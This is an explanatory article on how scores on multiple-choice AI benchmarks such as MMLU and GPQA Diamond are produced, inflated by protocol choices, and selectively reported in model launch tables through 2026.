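# Benchmark Saturation and Gaming of Multiple-Choice Leaderboards in Frontier AI Model Releases

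## Multiple-choice tests, leaderboards and launch tables

When a company releases a large language model, it usually publishes the model's scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Several of the best known are multiple-choice exams, each with a fixed set of questions and scored by the share answered correctly. Two of them, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, have appeared in so many model announcements that people now use their names as shorthand for how capable a model is.

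The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." The article traces them to a 1987 speech recognition test from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the leading AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods. That result helped bring on a long slump in funding. Funding recovered after a neural network won the ImageNet image-labelling contest by a wide margin in 2012.

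### One question and its score

Here is an invented question of the usual kind:

> A shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?
> (A) 4% lower  (B) The same  (C) 4% higher  (D) 20% lower

The correct answer is A, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The wrong options, known as distractors, strongly affect the question's difficulty. Option B is meant to catch anyone who assumes that the two changes cancel. A grading program compares the model's letter with the answer key, gives one point for a match and zero otherwise, and divides the total by the number of questions. A model that answers 188 out of 200 questions correctly has an accuracy of 94%.

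Someone who picked letters without reading the questions would still get about a quarter of them right. This is the chance level: 25% with four options, 10% with ten. To see how much of a score lies above it, suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. With chance level *c*, its accuracy *a* will on average be

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*, and therefore *k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

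Correcting for random guessing lowers a score of 94% on four-option questions to (0.94 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 92%. With ten options, it becomes a little over 93%. Low scores fall far more. For example, 40% on four options becomes 20%.

Taking a third of a point off for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 188 minus a third of 12 is 184, and 184 out of 200 is 92%. Such penalties are common in human exams (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026), but most AI leaderboards score answers only as right or wrong. On those leaderboards, "I don't know" scores no more than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

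The correction cannot change the order of models on a single test, because it rescales every score by the same rule. It also treats guessing crudely, as a random choice among all the options. A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the corrected score still includes some of that luck.

### Four tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8%, often quoted as the human level, is an estimate rather than the result of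 experts taking the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam where they could find it, about 87% for the medical questions, and made "an educated guess" elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, and its three smaller versions scored close to chance.

By 2024 the strongest models were clustered in the high 80s on MMLU, and Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small open models on the original questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and two existing collections of university-level questions. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write additional wrong options, bringing the total to ten per question. Human experts then reviewed the "wrong" options that Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged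 as possibly correct. The final benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Only 83% of them kept all ten options after the review, and the average is 9.47, so random guessing would score slightly above 10%.

Correcting for chance suggests that the loss of lucky guesses explains only a small part of a strong model's lower score on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model of mid-2024, scored 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, a drop of 16 points. After correction, the drop is still more than 15 points. Blind guessing matters more for weaker models. The much weaker Gemma-7B fell by 29 points, and the change in chance level explains about five of those points.

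David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a web search should not be enough to answer the questions. The set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by experts in those fields, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of AI tests. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions with four options each. Each question is worth about half a percentage point.

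Sources disagree on how well human experts score on GPQA Diamond. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on tools for running AI tests, reports Diamond scores of 65% for experts in the relevant field and 34% for non-experts with web access. Inspect Evals, however, gives the 65% alongside the full GPQA set. The unsigned index site labindex lists 65% for GPQA as a whole and 81.3% for experts on Diamond. Labindex is a weak source on its own, but the distinction is plausible. A model that scores 90% on Diamond is 25 points ahead of experts if their baseline is 65%, but only about nine points ahead if it is 81.3%.

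*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is only partly a multiple-choice test. Of its 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, 24% offer five or more options, and the rest call for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name. About 14% include an image. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote them, with a prize pool of $500,000 to attract good questions. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI started the project. *Nature* published a version in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

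Humanity's Last Exam is difficult partly because of how its organisers chose questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, partly because it was one of the models used to screen the questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They report no human score, and it is hard to see how one person could sit the whole exam.

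| Test | Year | Questions | Options | Chance level | Human score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 (14,079 in the test portion) | 4 | 25% | Crowd workers 34.5%; experts 89.8% (estimate) | 13%; 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 198 | 4 | 25% | Experts 81.3% (65% on GPQA as a whole) | 75% (53%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 12,032 | Up to 10 | Just over 10% | None in the main paper | – |
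| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 | 5 or more, on 24% of questions | At most 5% of the whole exam | None | – |

### Why the format spread

Multiple-choice tests are popular mostly because they are convenient. Hendrycks and colleagues considered having models write free text, but decided against it because such text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. Letter answers don't need a judge. A short program can grade 14,000 of them in moments, for almost nothing, and two laboratories that grade the same letters will get the same result.

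The format also let one test cover many subjects. Earlier language benchmarks had focused on linguistic skill and common sense, and models quickly outscored people on them, taking about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018. Exams for human students supplied many harder questions, with answers, in subjects such as law, medicine and physics. Averaging the results across subjects gave each model a single percentage that was easy to compare. Wang and colleagues describe MMLU, one such test, as having become the de facto standard.

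Wang and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions may miss depth of understanding that open answers would reveal. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Phan and colleagues say a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would be good evidence of expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own.

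### Launch tables, system cards and leaderboards

Most readers see these scores in a launch table, the table of benchmark results that a developer publishes with a new model. The developer chooses the tests, runs them on its own model and usually lists rivals' scores alongside. Those scores may come from the rivals' own announcements, and test conditions can differ. When Phan and colleagues charted older benchmarks for comparison, they had to put Google's MMLU score, obtained after showing the model five worked examples, alongside Anthropic's, obtained with none.

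The developer often publishes a system card with the model. This long technical document covers the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and tends to include testing details that don't fit in a launch table.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score on one or more tests, and anyone can run one. The academics who created MMLU-Pro keep a ranking for their own test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one for GPQA Diamond, and its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page now lists a top score of 96.3%. On Arena, another well-known leaderboard, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes, rather than an answer key, to calculate ratings like those of chess players.

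A score in an independent report can be the developer's own figure. Stanford HAI takes many of the scores in its widely cited yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from company disclosures and assumes that they are accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead compares the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report in release papers, blog posts and documentation with results from its own standardised runs.

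### Saturation, contamination and gaming

A test is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and its scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers differ slightly on whether scores must be near the ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, requires both scores near the ceiling and top scores that are statistically indistinguishable, according to the summary in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, requires only the loss of separation, which often but not always occurs near the top of the scale. Neither definition sets a fixed score at which a test becomes saturated. The ceiling may be below 100% because some questions have wrong answers in the key. A test's absence from a launch table does not establish that it is saturated, since *Benchmark-Based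 Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a developer may drop a test for reasons of cost or positioning.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which by 2020 already included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. In later training, the developer adjusts the model with example answers, human ratings or problems that a program can check, so that it follows instructions and solves tasks. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o's score from 53.5% to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but by only 1.5 points on MMLU.

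Contamination is a model's exposure to a test's questions or answers, in training or during the test. It can happen without anyone intending it. The MMLU questions, for example, came from free web pages, the kind of page developers collect for pre-training. A model with web search can also find questions or answers during the test, so Phan and colleagues checked the questions that a model could answer only with search and removed those that were easy to find online. They also hold back a private set of questions, reasoning that a model that does much better on the public ones has probably overfitted to them. Knowing that a model was exposed is not enough to determine how much its score rose, or whether it rose at all.

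Gaming means raising a published score without raising the ability it is taken to measure. Some gaming is deliberate. For example, a developer could train a model on the answer key, or enter a ranking with a special version that its customers will never use. But scores can also overstate ability without any intent to cheat. Kalai and colleagues note that developers in effect optimise scores throughout their work, when they select data, designs and training methods. A team that keeps whichever variant does best on MMLU will end up with a model somewhat better suited to MMLU than to real use.

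Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard, and said the company might have trained the model on test data. Stanford HAI records that Meta disputed the claims. Other researchers can measure an unusual gap between a model's public score and its performance elsewhere, but proving intent usually requires other evidence, such as internal records or an admission.

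## How a model's answers become a published score

Whoever runs a benchmark must decide how to word the questions, how much reasoning to allow, how many attempts to take and what to count as an answer. These choices, which make up the test protocol, can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models, yet launch tables usually omit most of them.

### Wording and solved examples

Vals AI, an independent testing firm, publishes an unusually full protocol on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. The firm gives each model the 198 questions in two ways. The first, called zero-shot, uses a prompt with the question, four lettered options and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with "The correct answer is" and a letter. The second, called five-shot, puts five solved questions, with explanations, before the real one.

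Solved examples mainly show the model what form the answer should take. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may not be a letter. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a made-up case in which the most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not among the options. An example or two makes such a reply less likely. Models trained to follow instructions may still answer in full sentences despite the examples. Claude 3 did this when Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, gave it the usual five examples, so they added the line "Answer with only a single letter."

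Details that no human candidate would notice can also affect a model's score. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues note in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) that an extra space between question and answer can change the result. The two sample prompts from Vals AI list the options for one physics question in different orders, so the correct answer is C in the first and D in the second.

### Reasoning before the answer

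Many recent models can reason at length before they reply, and the tester decides whether to let them. Vals AI tested several models with and without reasoning. The reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond and the non-reasoning version 62.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained less, rising from 79.6% to 85.9% with reasoning, and used about five times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per question.

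More reasoning does not always raise a model's score. One preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.6% without extra reasoning and 76.5% with it. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter et al., 2023) reports that some MMLU scores fell when models were asked to reason step by step, and suggests that reasoning helps little on a test of knowledge. Developers now often sell a model with several effort settings, from low to "max", which control how much it reasons. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its effort setting.

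### Several samples and a majority vote

A model can give different answers to the same question because the program that runs it usually picks each token partly at random. A tester can sample several answers per question, and the score then depends heavily on how the tester combines them.

Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly, and that its samples are independent. If the tester takes five samples and counts each one separately, the score will be about 60%. If the tester instead takes a majority vote, the model gets the point whenever three, four or five of the samples are right:

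10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

So the same model now scores about 68%. With 33 samples it would score about 88%. If the tester gives the point when any of the five samples is right, the score is 99%, because all five are wrong only 1% of the time.

Voting over several sampled answers makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, a vote over five samples lowers its accuracy to 32%. If its wrong answers are spread over three options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

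The assumption that a model's repeated answers are independent is doubtful, because a model that has misunderstood a question will tend to misunderstand it every time. In the extreme case, a model always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong, so voting does not change its score. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence, so the gain from voting should be measured for each model and test.

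Counting a question as correct if any of several sampled answers is right makes little sense on a multiple-choice test, because someone guessing blindly among four options would score 76% with five tries. The rule is more useful where a program can check each attempt. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks on a software reverse-engineering test in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

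### Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU

The best-known dispute about sampling began in December 2023, when Google announced its Gemini models. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. On its Gemini product page, Google compared that score with 86.4% for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and noted in a footnote that the two results came from "different prompting techniques".

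GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU came from the standard five-shot prompt. For Gemini Ultra, Google took 32 samples of step-by-step reasoning per question and applied a rule that its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. If agreement among the samples passed a threshold, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, Google discarded the samples and used the model's most probable answer without written reasoning. Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using a portion of MMLU separate from the test questions.

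The technical report contains like-for-like figures as well:

| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most probable answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned samples | 85.0% | About 87.3% |
| 32 samples with the threshold rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra trailed GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both models were given five examples, and led by 2.7 when both were scored with the threshold rule. Google's launch page compared Gemini's threshold-rule score with GPT-4's five-example score, which made the lead 3.6 points. Mai and Liang later wrote that this "was not a controlled comparison".

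Ordinary voting added only one point to Gemini Ultra's score, far less than in the independent case, and the threshold rule added five more. Since neither the vote nor the immediate answer scored above 85% alone, the two must have failed on somewhat different questions, and the level of agreement was a good guide to which one to trust. GPT-4's entire improvement came from ordinary voting.

Pichai and Hassabis defended the "new benchmark approach" by saying it let Gemini think more carefully before answering difficult questions. That describes the rule only partly, because when the 32 samples disagreed, as they probably did most often on hard questions, the rule used the model's immediate answer instead. The claim about human experts was fragile too. Gemini Ultra passed the 89.8% mark by only about a quarter of a point, the mark was an estimate, and with five examples in the prompt the model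 would have fallen six points short.

### Tools

A tester may also let the model search the web, run code or use other software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table lists Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, at 63.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, in a row labeled "w/ tools". Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the same model at 53% in June. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the firm's current version of the exam as one without tools. Tools probably explain much of the difference, although the graders and the exact questions may also have differed.

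The software around a model matters even more on tests where the model has to carry out a task. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the launch tables that four companies published in one week. On a test of office automation, Anthropic listed 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta listed 50.3% for the same model. Marie doubts that a gap this large reflects the model alone, and suspects differences in test version, tools, budgets or scoring. Multiple-choice tests leave less room for such differences, but a model with a search tool can look up answers on a test meant to measure what it knows.

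### Finding the answer letter

Once the model has responded, a grading program has to work out which option it chose. There are two main methods.

A program can directly read the probabilities a language model assigns to every token it might produce next. The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D after the word "Answer:" and takes the largest. In Hugging Face's example, a model that would have written "Zygote" still gets the point if the correct letter ranks highest among the four. This method always yields an answer, but the model can't reason first.

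A program can also let the model write a reply and search the text for a letter. Vals AI looks for phrases such as "answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. A reply ending "I would go with C" would not match, and would lose the point even if C were correct. Testers now have little choice of method for most commercial models. Mai and Liang stopped using probabilities because many companies, including Anthropic with Claude 3, did not provide them.

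In 2023 the choice of method caused a public argument over the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely downloadable models run by the company Hugging Face. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face then ran several models through three versions of the MMLU test code:

| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM code | Leaderboard's code |
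|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The three implementations used the same questions, and their prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options. The main difference was how they determined the model's answer. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, and Stanford's code checked which letter the model wrote. The leaderboard's code added up the probabilities of every token in each full option, letter and text together, and picked the option with the highest total. The leaderboard's method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points and put it behind Falcon-40B, which it beat easily under the other two methods. The same method raised Falcon-7B's score from near chance to 35%.

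In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, a user blamed a fault in how the code split text into tokens and estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. That increase alone would not explain the whole gap. Hugging Face resolved the issue by adopting updated code that matched the original method and rerunning every model.

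### How far small changes reorder a ranking

Alzahrani and colleagues tested this more systematically. They ran 11 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on more than 20 variations of MMLU that should have made no difference to someone who knew the answers. They shuffled the options, always put the correct answer in the same position, replaced the letters A to D with other symbols, and changed the scoring method. Some changes had little effect on the ranking, but others moved individual models by up to eight places.

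Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when Alzahrani and colleagues used rare symbols, or showed the model one option at a time and compared the probabilities. Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, similar in size, never moved more than a place or two. The researchers suspect that Yi-6B had adapted to the test's usual style, but they could not check this without its training data.

All 11 models favoured some positions or symbols over others. Akter and colleagues had found a similar bias in Gemini Pro, the mid-sized Gemini model, which chose D far too often. Such a bias matters most on questions a model can't otherwise answer, and these models had many of them. In the shuffling experiment, which used only three subjects, they scored between 24% and 45% on the shuffled questions. The two strongest models kept first and second place. Eight-place swings are unlikely among models that score 95%,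 since they have few questions left to guess on. But when the top ten models are within three points of one another, a very small shift in scores can change their order.

### What happens when outsiders rerun the test

Mai and Liang reran MMLU on 25 models with one standard prompt and compared the results with the published scores. Most scores were close, and the largest gap was five points, for Claude 2.1. All eight commercial models available only through their makers' services scored lower in the rerun, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points. Of the 17 openly downloadable models, only one fell by more than 0.2 points, and most rose slightly.

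One explanation is that companies had tuned their prompts to their own models. Another is that the standard prompt suited commercial chat models badly, as the trouble with Claude 3 suggests. In some cases the models also differed, because OpenAI and Google had tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not use. Mai and Liang could not separate these causes without the original prompts, which many companies did not publish. Gemini Pro ended up with three five-shot scores on MMLU: 71.8% from Google, 70.0% from Mai and Liang, and 65.2% from Akter and colleagues.

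The large gaps of 2023 seem to be absent from more recent scores on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference between the published score and its own for any of them. It also found no sign that developers had used majority voting without disclosing it. Six of the seven scores reported by the developers themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Each comparison had a margin of error of four to six points, so chance could easily produce differences that small, and Epoch AI's method could not detect inflation of that size.

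### Refusals

When a model declines to answer a question, the tester has to decide how to score the refusal. Refusals barely affected science exam scores until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that screened each prompt for risky topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before it reached the model. A filter cannot easily tell an exam question about a virus from a request for help with one.

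In Anthropic's API, a flagged question produced a refusal unless the customer turned on a fallback that sent the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) discloses that the firm ran its tests with the fallback on. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this setting and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as wrong, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch.

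Opus 4.8 correctly answered nearly 38% of the test under Fable 5's name, which accounts for the gap between those two scores. Opus 4.8 scores 92.4% on the whole test when it runs alone. If it did equally well on the questions passed to it, Fable 5 refused about 41% of the questions and got about 94% of the rest right.

The higher score therefore combines the answers of two models. The lower score reflects what a customer without the fallback would have received, but it is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge. A tester could also score only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself, but this would leave out most of the flagged subjects and make comparisons with other models uneven. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, published both a combined result and one for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Artificial Analysis published a combined score, and the fallback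 was used on about 8% of tasks across its index.

The effect of counting fallback answers as failures depends on the subject and on how strict the filters are. Vals AI (2026) found that it changed the MMLU-Pro score of Claude Opus 5, released in July, from 91.59% to 91.58%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the same change cut the September model's score on SRE Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, from 22.9% to 10.7%.

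### Averages and maximums

The last step is to combine the marks into one number. Even a plain average can give equal weight to each subject or to each question. If a model gets 90% of 100 history questions and 60% of 1,500 law questions right, its average across the two subjects is 75%, but its share of correct answers across all questions is 62%. The score also depends on which subjects are included. Stanford runs one leaderboard that uses all 57 MMLU subjects and another that uses five, and the same model often gets different scores on them.

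Testers also average over repeated runs to reduce the effect of luck. Fable 5's 93.18% must be such an average, because no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives that percentage. It equals 369 out of 396, which fits one run with each of Vals AI's two prompts. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog that cites Anthropic's system card, reports that Anthropic averages five trials at maximum effort for Fable 5 and takes competitors' figures from their own publications.

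For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead tested at several effort settings and published the best result for each test. The note under its launch table reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is one of these maximums, and the table does not list the setting that produced it.

The most expensive setting does not always score highest. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra on GPQA Diamond at 96.3% on the "xhigh" setting and 96.1% on "max". The 0.2-point difference is less than half a question, so the two settings are probably equally good on this test. Reporting the highest result from equally good settings inflates the score. If five settings are equally good and luck shifts each result by about one point (one standard deviation), the highest of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average, or roughly two questions. Averaging several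 runs at each setting would shrink the effect. Choosing the best of several model variants has the same statistical problem.

OpenAI's table lists Fable 5's score as 92.6%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives Anthropic's own figure for that release as 94%. With the two from Vals AI, there are four scores for essentially one model on one test. Three of them differ by less than two points, and the outlier is the score that counts refusals.

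### When a best-case score is fair

A good reason to choose the protocol that brings out a model's best performance is that a poorly suited one can hide an ability. The same model, LLaMA-65B, scored 48.8% on the leaderboard and 63.7% with other code. Missing an ability matters a great deal to anyone checking whether a model can do something at all, including something dangerous. Hugging Face considered ranking models by whichever method gave the highest average score across all of them, to "unlock" as many capabilities as possible. It hesitated partly because comparing only four letters may help weak models too much.

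The argument works for a claim about what one model can do, provided the method doesn't use the answer key to reach its answers. A majority vote qualifies, but awarding a point if any of five samples is correct does not, because it requires checking each sample against the key. The tester should also choose the settings before seeing the test results or on separate questions, as Google did with its threshold. OpenAI's maximum is weaker because it picks the setting that scores highest on the test itself, though the resulting error is likely to be a point or two at most.

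A fair comparison also requires treating the models equally. Google's technical report did this for MMLU by giving GPT-4 the same 32 samples and its own threshold, but the product page did not. Marie sees the same imbalance in the launch tables of September 2026, where a new model may be tested with the newest software and the highest reasoning setting while its competitors' results are older or from lower-effort settings.

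The best-case score may also describe something customers can't easily buy. Taking 32 samples costs roughly 32 times as much as taking one. OpenAI warns that its research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Someone who asked Fable 5 a biology question in June might have received an answer from Opus 4.8, or none at all.

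## Which results developers publish and which they leave out

A developer usually tests a new model on more benchmarks than it can fit in the launch table. It then chooses which results to print, which rival models to include, and sometimes which version of the model each score comes from. These choices can make a model look better than it is, even when every printed score is accurate.

### From MMLU to GPQA Diamond

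OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4 (2023) compared the model with rivals on seven academic benchmarks. Four were multiple-choice: MMLU, the school science exam ARC, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored above 95% on ARC and HellaSwag, which left later models little room to improve. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, which left more room, and MMLU became the result that rivals tried to beat.

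Anthropic introduced GPQA Diamond to launch tables with Claude 3 in March 2024. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's published score by only 0.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, Anthropic reported 50.4% for Opus and 35.7% for GPT-4, a lead of almost 15 points.

OpenAI got a similar benefit from GPQA six months later, when it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length. The model scored about three points higher than GPT-4o on MMLU, while on GPQA Diamond it scored 73.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also had people with doctorates answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, so the company could report that its model had outscored them.

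Multiple-choice tests still dominated these releases. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that three of the four datasets OpenAI published results on for o1-preview were multiple-choice, as were 66% of the tasks for Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

The next table shows scores on the main multiple-choice benchmarks for some of the best-known releases. A dash means the developer's main results table has no row for that benchmark. The scores for the two Claude releases of 2026 come from later pages of the system cards.

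| Release | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 86.8% | – | 50.4% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 88.6% | 73.3% | 51.1% (listed as GPQA) | – |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 90.8% | – | 73.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 90.8% | 84.0% | 71.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | – | 80.5% | 69.8% | 84.6% |
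| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | – | – | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | – | 87.1% | 87.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | – | – | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | – | – | – | 94.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | – | 96.0% | – |

Developers gradually dropped the original English MMLU from these tables during 2025, after the leading models' scores had clustered around 90%. Meta and Google replaced it with multilingual versions. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, kept reporting MMLU-Pro for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which ever featured it prominently.

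### OpenAI kept GPQA Diamond and Anthropic dropped it

In 2026 GPQA Diamond reached the point that MMLU had reached two years earlier, and the two companies responded differently.

OpenAI published 40 rows of results for GPT-6 Astra in September. It dropped MMLU and MMLU-Pro but kept GPQA Diamond, in a short "Academic" group with Humanity's Last Exam. The six models in the GPQA Diamond row scored from 92.6% to 96.0%. The same six scored from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

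OpenAI also presents saturation as an achievement in the announcement. It writes that Astra "saturates" a difficult mathematics test at 98% and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. It does not use the word for GPQA Diamond, where Astra's score of 96% may already be close to the ceiling.

Anthropic (2026) gave GPQA Diamond two short paragraphs in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reported a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5, averaged over five runs, but planned to stop reporting the test for future models because it considered GPQA Diamond "a saturated evaluation". It also left the score out of the summary table that opens the capabilities chapter.

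Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the filters that made Fable 5 refuse so many science questions. Anthropic's last GPQA Diamond score is therefore for Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved partners could use. That choice makes sense for measuring scientific knowledge, but the score is less informative for ordinary customers.

As it had said it would, Anthropic left a GPQA Diamond section out of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Later that month, OpenAI listed a GPQA Diamond score of 93.7% for Fable 5.1 in its own table. OpenAI does not explain in its notes whether it ran the test itself or took the figure from an outside tester.

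There is only poor evidence that Anthropic hid a decline, although the new model's 93.7% is slightly lower than the previous model's 94.1%. The difference is less than one question out of 198, and the two figures probably come from different testers. Anthropic also announced its plan in early June, and Fable 5.1's training data runs into that month, so the company could hardly have known the model's final score. This makes the announcement much better evidence of good faith than an explanation given after the result would have been.

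### What Anthropic kept

The September card still includes multiple-choice tests in other languages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages, and scored 93.0% on MILU, which tests knowledge of Indian culture in ten Indian languages and English. The card also still includes Humanity's Last Exam, on which the model scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Anthropic dropped INCLUDE, a collection of regional exams in 44 languages, after reporting a score of 90.5% in June.

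Retiring GPQA Diamond at 94.1% while keeping Global MMLU at 94.0% is odd. One defence is that the multilingual test measures whether a model's knowledge holds up outside English. A high average can also hide a weak result in a language with little text online. That defence is strongest when a developer publishes each language's score, because an average of 94% alone separates strong models no better than the English version did.

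Average scores on Global MMLU now do little to distinguish models. Anthropic reported 93.2% for Mythos 5 in June and 93.6% for Fable 5, which has the same weights, in September. Each figure came from a single run, and the conditions may have differed slightly. Fable 5.1 beat the September figure by 0.4 points, the same amount the older model's score had moved between the two cards, so the apparent improvement could easily be noise.

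Anthropic stopped reporting many tests between June and September, including GPQA Diamond. It also dropped SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, and GraphWalks, a test of following links through a very long text, on which one score had reached 99.96%. It replaced some other tests with harder versions. For example, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on its replacement, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

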